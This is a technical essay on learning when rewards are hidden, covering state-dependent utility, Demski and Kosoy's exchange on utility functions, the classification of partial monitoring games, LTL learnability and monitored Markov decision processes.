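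| Second description: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second description: utility of a happy monster | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability times utility, in both | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first description, Alice cooks pasta because she thinks the monster prefers it. In the second, she has no idea what it prefers, but a happy pasta-lover matters four times as much to her as a happy rice-lover. She would make the same choices between acts under either description. As Baccelli notes, a theorist could attribute the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms and explain all their differences in behaviour by utility.

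Even a probability of zero is open to reinterpretation. An agent who is certain there is no monster makes the same choices as one who thinks there may be a monster but regards all consequences as equally good if there is one.

Baccelli points out that an agent's preferences reveal more about its desires than about its beliefs. Multiplying the utilities within a state by a positive number does not change which consequences the agent prefers there, or which differences between them it finds larger. An observer with Alice's complete ranking of acts could therefore work out that she wants the monster to be happy, whichever dish it prefers. But the complete ranking includes acts that no cook can perform, such as "the monster is happy in either case". An observer who sees only that she chooses pasta over rice cannot tell whether she wants the monster to be happy.

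The problem also arises for perfectly observable events. A man whose wife is about to have an operation may refuse a bet that pays if she dies, because money would mean little to him then, not because he thinks her death is unlikely. The economist Robert Aumann discussed this problem of state-dependent utility in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. It was published in 1987 as an appendix to an essay by Jacques Drèze, who had raised the issue ten years before the letter.

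Sometimes state-dependent utility leads to choices that violate Savage's axioms. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, describe a buyer of life insurance whose utility equals the amount of money if he is alive and its square root if he is dead. Event F has probability 1/20 and lies within the states where he is alive. Event G has probability 1/3 and lies within the states where he is dead. A 100-dollar prize has expected utility 100/20 = 5 on F and 10/3 ≈ 3.3 on G, so he prefers to bet on F. A 25-dollar prize has expected utility 1.25 on F and about 1.67 on G, so he prefers to bet on G. Savage's test, which takes the preferred bet to be on the event he thinks more likely, therefore ranks F above G with the first prize and G above F with the second.

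None of this makes Alice's choice irrational, because pasta is the better choice under every description of her. But the description does affect worst-case regret. In the first description, always cooking pasta has a regret of 1 per meal if the monster prefers rice, and always cooking rice has a regret of 1 per meal if it prefers pasta, so the two policies tie. In the second description the figures are 0.4 and 1.6, so pasta is much safer. Bayesian regret does not depend on the description, because it uses only the products of probability and utility. Learnability does not depend on it either, because an average regret that tends to zero still does so when multiplied by a positive constant. But minimising worst-case regret requires deciding how much a happy monster of one kind is worth compared with the other, and Alice's ranking of acts does not determine that.

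### Assumptions that restore a single probability

The simplest remedy is to assume, as Savage did, that a consequence is worth the same in every state. That picks out the first description of Alice, but her preferences cannot confirm the assumption, because the second description fits them equally well. Baccelli adds that stricter axioms of the same type would not help, since preferences over acts cannot express the assumption. The assumption is also implausible for some decisions. According to *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997), the usual requirement that the same consequences be possible in every state makes no sense when there is a risk of death or serious injury.

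Another remedy is to fix the scale of utility by convention. Karni and Schmeidler mention a rule that gives the worst consequence in every state the value 0 and the best the value 1. For Alice, this gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 whichever description one starts from. They also propose a rule for investors, under which the first dollar gained adds the same utility in every state. This preserves a classic result about when cautious people buy a risky asset, but the resulting probabilities can change with the investor's wealth. Karni and Schmeidler warn that probabilities chosen by such rules may not match what the person believes. If Alice does care more about pasta-loving monsters, the 0-to-1 rule gives probabilities that differ from her beliefs.

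A third approach asks the agent for more preferences. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the agent ranks ordinary acts and also lotteries with stated odds over state-prize pairs. Alice might have to compare "the monster prefers pasta and is happy" with "the monster prefers rice and is happy". Under the first description she is indifferent, and under the second she picks the pasta-lover. If her two rankings agree within each state, they determine her probabilities, except for states in which she does not care what happens. However, *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* finds that an older system, which starts from an arbitrary auxiliary probability, does not guarantee a unique answer.

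Nobody can run such a lottery, because that would mean setting the monster's tastes by a draw, so Alice has to answer hypothetically. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that every complete solution has this feature, since the agent's preferences must extend beyond anything it could choose. Baccelli rejects the view, held by many theorists, that the problem is solvable only if the agent can influence which state comes about. If that view were right, Alice would have no solution, because she can change the monster's dinner but not its tastes.

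So undetectable goals differ less sharply from ordinary ones than the harsh critic supposes. Even when the event is a surgical operation, a person's choices are consistent with more than one set of beliefs. The monster makes this problem worse in practice, because an observer cannot offer Alice any bet on it and has only her hypothetical answers and her cooking as evidence.

### Preferences without complete worlds

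Demski returned to the subject in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, and utility is a function that assigns a number to each world. The function is also assumed to be computable, meaning that a program given the description can calculate the utility to any required precision and then stop.

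Demski prefers reductive utility to standard reinforcement learning on observability, because a function of worlds can depend on things that nobody observes. But he objects that the reductive view ties utility too closely to physical facts. On this view, an agent that knew everything about the world could have no doubt about what is valuable, unless the answer were somehow part of the physical description. The view therefore does not allow for an agent that knows exactly which state it is in but not which state is worth having.

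Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their theory starts from events, which are propositions the agent can think about, such as "I cook pasta". It does not require that any event be complete, so the agent may always be able to add further detail. The agent gives each event a probability P and a value U, and for any events E and A these must satisfy

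U(E) = [U(E and A)·P(E and A) + U(E and not A)·P(E and not A)] / P(E).

The value of cooking pasta is thus the average of its value if the monster likes pasta and its value if the monster does not, weighted by the probability of each. This has the form of ordinary expected utility, except that the agent does not calculate U(E) from the utilities of worlds. It can start with a judgement about the event itself, and the equation only requires the agent's judgements to be consistent with one another.

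The main example in the essay is a button. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it presses the button on any day, however late, and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can report 10 as soon as it finds a press. In a world where the press never comes, the program searches forever, so this utility is not computable. (Kosoy's continuity condition excludes the goal for the same reason that it excluded the lamp that must burn forever.)

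An agent that values events does not need to finish the search. Demski supposes that the agent assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. After three such days, they are 1/9 and about −7.8. Each step is a simple calculation. Since pressing the button is worth 10 at once, the agent would press it immediately.

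Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a theory in which an agent's probabilities behave like prices in a market where traders look for inconsistencies to exploit. In the discussion below the essay, he describes a market that also trades shares in utility. The shares pay out if the agent gets feedback, but even if it never does, they settle at some price, as collector's items do, and traders make the prices consistent by exploiting any inconsistency. Demski describes this as fully subjective utility with no outside feedback. It is his most specific account of how an agent could reason about an unobservable reward.

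Another obvious weakness of the account is that if delay brings some benefit, such an agent may put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will press it one day. It would then never achieve its goal, even though a single press would have been enough. Demski accepts this behavior as perfectly coherent, but says that people might object strongly if a system they had built behaved this way. He would like to correct it with feedback, but left how to do so for later work.

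### Kosoy's objections to the essay

Kosoy replied that utility functions like the one in the button example are strange and poorly motivated, and that there may be no best policy for them. If each day of waiting adds a little utility and never pressing the button is a disaster, then whatever day the agent picks to press it, the next day would be better. Demski answered that one could ask for a limit on the loss instead of a perfect policy. He wanted to describe the full range of coherent preferences to avoid ruling out any that humans have. He suspected that this would eventually help find the right guarantees for learning, but said he had done nothing to check.

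In a later review of the essay, Kosoy agreed that it raises one real problem, which is how to translate goals from one model of the world into another. But she thought the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their values, and prove that the resulting agent has useful properties. She also saw no need to give up utility functions, since infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the same problem while keeping them. She conceded, however, that its monotonicity principle is a drawback.

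She also doubted that valuing events makes uncomputable utilities manageable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random before the first day, and the agent presses the button on day n exactly when the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process for any number of days. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button equals the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. Here the agent cannot calculate the value of the event either, so Demski's example works only because he chose convenient probabilities.

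Kosoy wrote that she distrusts "generalization for the sake of generalization" and would rather understand the simplest interesting case first. That resembles her 2019 doubt about whether undetectable goals are worth studying, but in the review she was writing about uncomputable utility, which is a different problem. The monster's happiness is trivial to compute from a description of the world that includes the monster, but nobody can detect it. Anyone can see the button being pressed, and the only difficulty is establishing that it never will be.

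## The case that impossible problems mark where learning ends

A learning theorist can also keep impossible problems in the theory and try to prove exactly which problems are impossible. Demski leaned towards this approach in his exchange with Kosoy. The best example comes from partial monitoring, the study of repeated choices in which the learner sees a signal that may not reveal the loss. Theorists have sorted every finite partial monitoring problem by how fast regret must grow, and they call the impossible ones hopeless games.

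### The loss matrix and the feedback matrix

A finite partial monitoring game has a learner, an opponent, and fixed lists of actions and outcomes. Before the first round, the opponent secretly chooses an outcome for every round. In each round, the learner picks an action, receives a signal, and suffers a loss that it does not see. The loss matrix gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and the feedback matrix gives the signal. The learner knows both matrices from the start, but not the outcomes.

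A loss is a reward with the sign reversed. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have been best to play in every round. The minimax regret of a game is the lowest worst-case expected regret that any policy can achieve. The learner's actions do not affect the outcomes, so there are no traps.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses a spam filter as an example. The filter can put a message in the spam folder, deliver it to the inbox, or ask the user whether it is spam. Misfiling a message incurs a loss of 1, and asking incurs a loss of c, whatever the answer.

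| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Signal if spam | Signal if legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File as spam | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Ask | c | c | "spam" | "legitimate" |

Nobody complains about misfiled messages in this game, so the filter learns about its mistakes only by asking.

### Cells and neighbouring actions

Suppose that a fraction p of the messages is spam. The average loss per message is 1−p for filing everything as spam, p for delivering everything, and c for always asking. The cell of an action is the set of outcome frequencies for which no other action has a lower average loss. If c is 0.3, delivering is best when p is at most 0.3, filing as spam is best when p is at least 0.7, and asking is best in between. If c is 0.8, asking is never best, so its cell is empty and the other two cells meet at p = 0.5.

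Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border. With two outcomes, as here, the cells are intervals and the border is a point. With three outcomes, the cells are regions of a triangle, and neighbours must share an edge, not just a corner. When c is 0.3, asking is a neighbour of both filing actions, which are not neighbours of each other. When c is 0.8, the filing actions are neighbours.

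The learner only has to compare neighbouring actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that if an action is worse than the best one by some amount, it is worse than one of its neighbours by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. A learner that does well against the neighbours of every action it uses therefore does well overall.

### When the signals reveal which action is better

To compare actions a and b, the learner can attach a number v(k, s) to each combination of an action k and a signal s. The pair is globally observable if some choice of these numbers satisfies, for every outcome i,

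Σ v(k, Φ(k,i)) = L(a,i) − L(b,i),

where the sum runs over all actions k, L is the loss matrix and Φ is the feedback matrix. The learner plays only one action per round, so it sees only one term of the sum. But if it chooses action k with probability P(k), it can divide the number it observes by P(k), and the result is on average equal to the whole sum. In this way it gets an unbiased estimate of how much worse a was than b.

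The pair is locally observable if a and b are neighbours and the numbers can be zero for every other action, so the signals from a and b are enough. (Lattimore and Szepesvári also allow signals from any action that is optimal on the whole border between the two cells.) A game is globally or locally observable if all its pairs of neighbours are.

When c is 0.8, the filter has to compare filing a message as spam with delivering it. The difference in loss is −1 for a spam message and +1 for a legitimate one. Assigning −1 to the answer "spam", +1 to the answer "legitimate" and 0 to every other signal gives a sum equal to this difference for both kinds of message, so the game is globally observable. It is not locally observable, because filing as spam and delivering each produce the same signal for every message, so any numbers assigned to their signals have the same sum for spam and legitimate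 messages.

When c is 0.3, the filter has to compare each filing action with asking. The difference in loss between delivering and asking is 0.7 for spam and −0.3 for a legitimate message, and the filter can assign these values to the two answers it gets by asking. Asking is one of the two neighbouring actions in each comparison, so the game is locally observable.

The learner does not need to find out its losses. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a game with two actions and four outcomes in which the signal always reveals which action was better, and by how much. In two of the outcomes, however, both actions incur an extra loss of 1/2 that no signal reveals. The learner cannot work out how much it has lost, even with unlimited data, yet the game is locally observable and the learner's average regret tends to zero.

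Taken literally, Kosoy's restriction would exclude this game, because outcomes that no experiment can distinguish have different losses. Subtracting the surcharge from both actions' losses fixes this, because it leaves every regret unchanged and the remaining losses depend only on what the signal reveals. The observability test gives the right answer without this fix, since it uses only the differences between the actions' losses.

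### Four rates of regret and nothing between them

The classification theorem, in the form that Lattimore and Szepesvári proved for all finite games, sorts them by how minimax regret grows with the number of rounds T:

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No two actions are neighbours | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, with at least one pair of neighbours | About T^(1/2) |
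| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | About T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Proportional to T |

Here "about" means up to constants and, for easy games, logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, T^(1/2) is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. No finite game has minimax regret that grows like T^(0.6) or T^(0.9). A diagram in *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) labels the gaps between the possible exponents "No games here".

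The class of the spam filter game depends on whether the filter can ask and, if so, on the loss c from asking. The game is trivial when c = 0, because always asking incurs no loss. It is easy when c is between 0 and 1/2, and hard when c is above 1/2. If the filter cannot ask, the game is hopeless.

Easy and hard games differ in how much loss the learner must accept to get information when it needs it. At c = 0.3, it is hard to tell whether delivering or asking is better only when p is close to 0.3. Asking then incurs almost the same loss as delivering, so the filter can collect answers at little extra loss. If the two actions' losses differ by Δ per message, the filter needs roughly 1/Δ² answers to identify the better one, which adds about 1/Δ to its total loss. If Δ is below 1/√T, the filter may never identify the better action, but choosing wrongly then adds at most √T in total.

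At c = 0.8, the hard choice is between the two filing actions when p is close to 0.5. Either one has an expected loss of about 0.5 per message, so asking instead of filing adds 0.3 to the loss. Over a million messages, asking 10,000 times adds 3,000 and gives an estimate of p that is typically off by 0.005. An error of that size can lead the filter to choose the wrong filing action, which adds 0.01 per message, or about 10,000 in total. Asking only 100 times adds 30, but the possible loss from choosing wrongly rises to about 100,000. The best compromise is to ask on the order of T^(2/3) times, and regret then grows at the same rate.

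Dividing T^(2/3) by T gives an average regret that shrinks like T^(-1/3). Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the rate in Kosoy's Theorem 2, where the agent must also interrupt its work to measure its reward.

When asking incurs a loss above 1/2, it is a dominated action, meaning that it is never the best choice for any mix of messages. Yet deleting it would turn a hard game into a hopeless one. The game stays hard however large the loss from asking is, although at a loss of 1,000 the filter would have to handle many thousands of messages before asking could be worthwhile.

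### How theorists found the borders

Bartók and colleagues credit Piccolboni and Schindelhauer with first separating hopeless games from learnable ones. In 2001, the two defined global observability and proved that their algorithm keeps regret to about T^(3/4) in every finite game that has this property, while in all other finite games every algorithm has worst-case regret proportional to T. Identifying the hopeless games was thus among the field's first results, and it came well before anyone knew the correct regret rates for the others.

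In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that the same algorithm achieves a rate of T^(2/3). They also proved that no algorithm can do better in the spam filter game with c = 1. Many other games were known to allow T^(1/2), such as those in which the learner sees its own loss. Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors left open which games allow a rate faster than T^(2/3).

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) classifies almost all games with two outcomes as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. In these games, an action's signal either reveals the outcome or reveals nothing. One can therefore find a game's class by removing the dominated actions and ordering the rest by their loss under the first outcome. If only one action is left, the game is trivial. Otherwise, it is easy if no two consecutive actions are both uninformative. If some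 consecutive pair is uninformative, the game is hard when at least one action, even a dominated one, reveals the outcome, and hopeless when none does.

*Minimax Regret of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games in Stochastic Environments* (Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes, provided that the outcomes are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. The 2013 article by Bartók and colleagues covers opponents who may choose any sequence of outcomes, but excludes what they call degenerate games.

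The spam filter with c = 1/2 is one of these. Asking is never the single best action, because it is among the best only at p = 0.5, where it ties with both filing actions. Antos and colleagues could only place the regret of such games between T^(1/2) and T^(2/3). They conjectured that the classification would still hold if one counted these tied actions when lining up the others. In 2018 Lattimore and Szepesvári settled the question for all finite games and showed that the filter with c = 1/2 is easy. They also corrected mistakes in the earlier proofs, including one that came from swapping an expectation and a maximum.

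The theorem describes only how regret grows, and the constants can be large. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) gives an algorithm whose regret in non-degenerate easy games with k actions and d outcomes is at most 6(d+1)k^(3/2)·√(T ln k). For the spam filter with c below 1/2, this bound is about 98√T, or 98,000 over a million messages. Over only a few thousand messages, it would give no useful guarantee.

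### Why hopeless games force linear regret

Suppose that a and b are neighbours but no choice of numbers v satisfies the equation for global observability. Then, by linear algebra, some shift in the outcome frequencies changes the difference in average loss between a and b without changing the distribution of signals for any action.

The argument starts from outcome frequencies on the border between the two cells, where a and b are equally good. A small shift in one direction makes a better than b by an amount Δ per round, and an equal shift in the other direction makes b better by Δ. The two resulting environments are observationally equivalent, so a policy chooses its actions the same way in both. If the shift is small enough, any action's regrets in the two environments sum to at least Δ per round. Over T rounds, the policy's two regrets therefore sum to at least ΔT, and the larger is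 at least ΔT/2. Since Δ depends only on the matrices, the learner cannot reduce it, and regret stays proportional to T.

Lattimore and Szepesvári use the same construction to show that regret must grow faster in hard games than in easy ones. In a hard game, the shift leaves the signals of the two neighbours unchanged but changes the signal of some other action. The learner can tell the environments apart only by playing an action with a higher loss than either neighbour.

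In the spam filter without the option to ask, the border is at p = 0.5. No signal ever changes, so p can shift to either 1 or 0. This gives Δ = 1 and a regret of at least T/2. The problem is the same as the lamp that is always on, with two indistinguishable kinds of mail in place of two transition rules, and the same as Alice's choice between pasta and rice.

A game can be hopeless even when the learner gets some feedback. Bartók and colleagues describe one that works like a game with a loaded die. In each round, the loss for the first action is the number on the top face, and the loss for the second is the number on the bottom face, which is 7 minus the top. The learner sees the top face when it shows 1, 2, 3 or 4, but cannot tell a 5 from a 6.

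The learner gets plenty of information here. When the die shows 5 or 6, it knows that the second action was better, but not whether by 3 or by 5. Suppose that in every nine rounds, on average, the die shows 1 four times and 5 or 6 the other five times. In the four rounds where it shows 1, the first action is better by 5 each, or 20 in total. If the other five rounds are all 5s, the second action recovers 15, so the first is better by 5 over nine rounds. If they are all 6s, the second action recovers 25 and is better by 5. The learner sees the same thing in both cases, so whatever it does, it loses at least 2.5 per nine rounds on average in one of them.

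This game is not learnable, because it fails the equation for global observability. Outcomes 5 and 6 give identical signals under both actions, so the numbers attached to those signals have the same sum for both outcomes. But the equation requires that sum to equal the difference in loss, which is 3 for the first outcome and 5 for the second. Someone inspecting the game informally might miss this, since most faces are visible and the learner always knows which action won the round.

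### What the hopeless class contributed

Proving that the hopeless games cannot be learned turned a collection of guarantees into a necessary and sufficient condition for learnability. An algorithm with low regret proves only that some games are learnable. Without an impossibility proof for the remaining games, nobody could know whether they needed a better algorithm or were beyond any algorithm. The condition is global observability, and anyone who can write down the two matrices can check it before the first round by solving a system of linear equations.

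The condition also shows what would make a hopeless game learnable. An engineer whose spam filter is hopeless needs a source of labels, because a cleverer learning rule would not help. With labels the game becomes learnable, and it becomes easy if a label costs less than half as much as a misfiled message. A theory that excluded hopeless games by definition could not make this comparison, because the filter without labels would not count as a problem.

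*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) extends the question from finite matrices to problems where reward and observations both depend linearly on certain features. Whether the learner can succeed still depends on how the feedback relates to the reward. A reward is therefore undetectable only relative to the available feedback, and a classification can record this relation for each problem.

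A sceptic can answer that theorists pay very little attention to hopeless games once they have identified them. Bartók and colleagues note that these games have linear regret, then restrict the rest of their article to globally observable games. In *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) study games in which the learner sees some context, such as the text of an email, before each choice. They set aside both trivial and hopeless games as "not interesting from an algorithm design perspective".

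This is reasonable for their purpose. In a trivial game one action is always best, and in a hopeless game no algorithm can make average regret tend to zero, so neither has a better growth rate of regret to aim for. The remark closely resembles Kosoy's doubt that undetectable goals are interesting to study, and it comes from specialists in the field that offers the best argument against her.

But Balagopalan and colleagues set these games aside only after using the classification theorem to identify them. One of their examples, an easy game, shows why this matters. A service answers questions with a cheap language model and can send any question to an expensive one, whose answers they assume to be correct. Sending a question on incurs a loss of 1, and a wrong answer incurs a larger loss, say 5. The service learns whether the cheap model was right only when it consults the expensive one and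 compares their answers.

Suppose instead that the service discards the cheap model's answer before the expensive model's answer arrives, a variation that is not in the paper. The actions and losses are the same as before, but the signals no longer reveal whether the models agreed, so the game is hopeless. To minimize its worst-case regret, the service would use the cheap model for one question in five, and that regret would still be 0.8 per question. The two versions differ only in whether the software keeps the first answer long enough to compare it with the second, which a designer could easily overlook without the theorem.

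The sceptic is right that algorithm designers can do little with hopeless games, but this does not justify leaving those games out of the theory from the start. A stronger defence of Kosoy is that partial monitoring's classification theorem applies to a simple setting, in which the games are finite, the learner knows the loss and feedback matrices, and its actions never affect later outcomes. The theorem does not cover the agents Kosoy works with, which change the state of their environment. Monitored MDPs, in which a separate process decides when the agent sees its reward, do include changing states. Her restriction may still be the more practical choice where nobody has found an equally exact test of learnability.

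Hopeless games, where linear regret is unavoidable, also differ in how bad they are. Lattimore and Szepesvári end their article by asking for a finer definition of regret that would separate good algorithms from poor ones in these games.

### Goals that depend on an endless future

Learning can also fail when the learner sees every state and knows exactly what the goal is. Yang studies this case for goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time, such as "the alarm never sounds" or "the robot eventually reaches the door". Whether such a goal is achieved depends on the entire infinite history. The learner does not know how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another.

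Yang applies the "probably approximately correct" standard, which lets the learner practise before choosing a policy. The amount of practice may depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the size of the environment, but not on the unknown probabilities. Yang proves that the only learnable goals in linear temporal logic are the finitary ones, which a limited number of rounds can settle. "The alarm does not sound in the first 1,000 rounds" is finitary, unlike "the alarm never sounds".

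In a simple example of the problem, an agent has to run one of two machines forever, and its goal is that an alarm never sounds. One machine is perfectly safe. The other sets off the alarm with some small probability ε in each round, so the alarm is certain to sound eventually if that machine runs forever. The agent does not know which machine is which or the value of ε.

Suppose the agent may practise for 10,000 rounds, and alarms during practice do not count. If ε is one in a million, the chance that it hears any alarm is less than 1 percent. It will then almost always have to choose between two machines that have behaved identically. In at least one of the two possible arrangements, it will pick the faulty machine nearly half the time or more. No fixed amount of practice, even a billion rounds, is enough for every ε, because ε could be smaller still.

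Yang also shows that any computable, continuous goal is learnable. Kosoy likewise requires rewards to be continuous. A discounted sum of computable, bounded rewards is both computable and continuous, because events in the distant future hardly affect it. The alarm goal is not continuous, for the same reason that the reward for a lamp that burns forever is not.

With the monster, or with the lamp that is always on, the data never favour either hypothesis. The faulty machine is a different kind of problem because its hypotheses are not observationally equivalent. For any fixed ε above zero, an agent that keeps testing both machines will eventually hear the alarm and know which one to avoid. But there is no number of rounds, fixed in advance, after which it can safely stop testing.

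Satisfying Yang's condition also does not make an unobservable goal learnable. The goal "the monster is happy in the next round" is computable, and it is continuous because it depends on a single round. Alice still cannot learn it, because Yang's result covers only learners that see the state, and she does not.

The remedies are different too. If the agent with the two machines knew that a faulty machine sounds the alarm at least once per 1,000 rounds on average, it could test one machine for 5,000 rounds and learn with more than 99 percent confidence whether that machine is faulty. It could also aim for a long but limited period of silence. Yang extends this second idea to goals that no program can compute and calls it limit PAC-learnability, in which a sequence of learnable goals approaches the original one. Alice, however, would still have no evidence about what the monster likes if she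 shortened her horizon to a single meal.

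## What can be guaranteed when a reward stays hidden

However long she cooks, Alice cannot expect to do nearly as well as someone who knows what the monster likes, but she could still look for a weaker guarantee. Theorists have proved some by comparing the learner with a reference agent that knows less, and others by assuming the worst about rewards the learner never sees. Another approach is to assume that something visible carries information about the reward. If these guarantees are worth having, there is less reason to share Kosoy's doubt about whether undetectable rewards are interesting.

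### A reference agent that knows only the signals

In a partial monitoring game, ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single action for the outcomes that actually occurred. *Minimizing Regret* (Rustichini, 1999) studies a weaker comparison, in which the reference agent knows how often each action would have produced each signal but not the outcomes behind those signals. It therefore has to allow for the worst outcomes consistent with those frequencies.

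Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz, in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, write this as a formula. Let p be a mixed action, which gives each action a probability, and let q be the frequencies of the outcomes. The expected reward per round is r(p, q), and H(q) lists the signal frequencies that each action would produce. If the signal frequencies are Δ, the reward that p guarantees is

g(p, Δ) = min r(p, q), taken over all q with H(q) = Δ.

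Rustichini's regret per round is the highest such guarantee, max g(p, H(q̄)) over all p, minus the learner's average reward, where q̄ denotes the true outcome frequencies. Rustichini proved that in every finite game, including the hopeless ones, some strategy keeps this regret from staying above zero in the long run, whatever the outcomes.

If the signals determine the average reward of every action, the minimum is taken over a single value, so the benchmark equals the ordinary one. In all other games, it can be lower than the ordinary benchmark but never higher.

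The lamp that is always on can be treated as a game in which the hidden outcome decides whether left or right earns 1. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* calls this kind of game "matching pennies in the dark" and argues that the ordinary benchmark is too strict for it. An agent that goes left with probability p can guarantee an expected reward of only the smaller of p and 1−p, so the best guarantee is 1/2, which comes from tossing a coin. A learner that tosses a coin in every round therefore has an expected Rustichini regret of zero from the start, even though it has learned nothing and its ordinary regret is still T/2.

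The guarantee does exclude some behaviour, such as always going left, which earns nothing if the right rule is true and so falls 1/2 per round below the benchmark. But tossing a coin instead is doubtful advice for an agent that gives the left rule probability 0.9, since it would reduce the agent's expected reward by 0.4 per round to guard against a possibility the agent considers unlikely.

Kosoy's effective reward similarly made regret vanish by taking knowledge away from the reference agent. Kosoy's calculation replaced that knowledge with a prior, whereas Rustichini's assumes the worst case.

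### A hopeless game in which the signals still help

The weaker benchmark is more demanding when the signals carry some information. Lugosi and colleagues give a game with two actions and three outcomes, which we can call good, middling and bad rounds. The first action earns 1 in a good round and nothing otherwise. The second always earns 1/2. After each round the learner sees a lamp, which is green after every good round and red after every bad one. After a middling round it is green with a fixed probability, here 80 percent.

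| Share of green signals | Smallest possible share of good rounds | Best guaranteed reward | Action that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | First |
| 95% | 75% | 0.75 | First |
| 90% | 50% | 0.5 | Either |
| 80% | 0% | 0.5 | Second |

If 80 percent of the signals are green, all the rounds may have been middling, in which case the second action is better. Or 80 percent of the rounds may have been good and 20 percent bad, in which case the first action would have earned 0.8. The signals have the same distribution in both cases, so ordinary regret must grow in proportion to T. A learner that keeps to the second action may lose 0.3 per round without finding out.

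To meet Rustichini's benchmark, this learner still has to attend to the signals. If 95 percent of them are green, it has to earn about 0.75 per round, which it cannot do by taking the safe action or tossing a coin.

Rustichini's proof did not provide a practical algorithm, and Lugosi and colleagues constructed the first efficient ones. The most general of these divides time into blocks, estimates the signal frequencies in each block, and shifts probability towards actions that raise the guaranteed reward. Because the signals may depend on the action, it must also occasionally try every action at random. Ignoring constants, a learner with a million rounds would use blocks of about 4,000 rounds and act at random about 6 percent of the time.

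Regret per round shrinks roughly like T^(-1/5) under this algorithm, and like T^(-1/3) under another that works when the signals are not random. *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring. Calibration-Based Optimal Algorithms* (Perchet, 2011) achieved T^(-1/3) for random signals too, which is the best possible rate in general. Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants, regret per round is about 0.01 at this rate, compared with 0.06 at T^(-1/5). Perchet's learner repeatedly picks a prediction of the signal frequencies from a finite list and plays the mixture with the best guarantee for that prediction. The predictions are calibrated, meaning that over the rounds where the learner made a given prediction, the true frequencies were closer to it than to any other on the list.

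The four-way classification of finite games does not hold for Rustichini regret. According to *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, the lowest achievable Rustichini regret in some finite games grows like T^(4/7), a rate that ordinary regret never has in a finite game.

### Monitored decision processes

In partial monitoring, the learner's actions never affect later outcomes. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) considers agents whose actions change their environment. Its example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner or from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is just as undesirable.

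A monitored MDP links two processes: an environment, with its usual states, actions and rewards, and a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. The monitor also has states and actions, such as a sensor that is on or off and a button that switches it, and it can give the agent a negative reward for being monitored. The agent sees the states of both processes and aims to maximize the total reward from both, including the rewards it does not see.

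A missing reward is therefore different from a reward of zero. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that earns 1 for watering a dry plant and can accept a penalty of 0.2 to see its reward in a given round. An agent that counted missing rewards as zero never stopped accepting the penalty, because watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 when it saw the reward and nothing when it didn't. Another agent learned to predict the reward, soon stopped choosing to see it, and came close to the best possible return.

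An agent may be unable to see some rewards no matter what it does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. They call two monitored MDPs indistinguishable if they are observationally equivalent and differ only in the environment's rewards. A monitored MDP is solvable if it is distinguishable from every other, and unsolvable otherwise.

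Mohammedalamen and Bowling define "solvable" more broadly, as having one policy that is optimal for all the indistinguishable reward functions. In the earlier example, an agent's two actions earn either 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.9, and it never sees which. Kazemipour and colleagues would call this problem unsolvable, but Mohammedalamen and Bowling would call it solvable because the first action is best either way. They call a problem "hopeless" only if every policy is optimal for some indistinguishable reward function, which is slightly different from the word's meaning in partial monitoring.

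### Why optimism never ends

For unsolvable processes, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for a minimax-optimal policy. They replace every reward the agent can never see with its lowest possible value, then look for the best policy in the resulting process. In a solvable process there is nothing to replace, so the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of any action they have rarely tried. The bonus is typically β/√N, where β is a constant and N is the number of tries. It shrinks as N grows, so the agent eventually stops trying poor actions. When the reward is hidden, however, N has to count how often the agent has seen the reward. If the agent never sees it, the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps returning to an action that reveals nothing about that reward.

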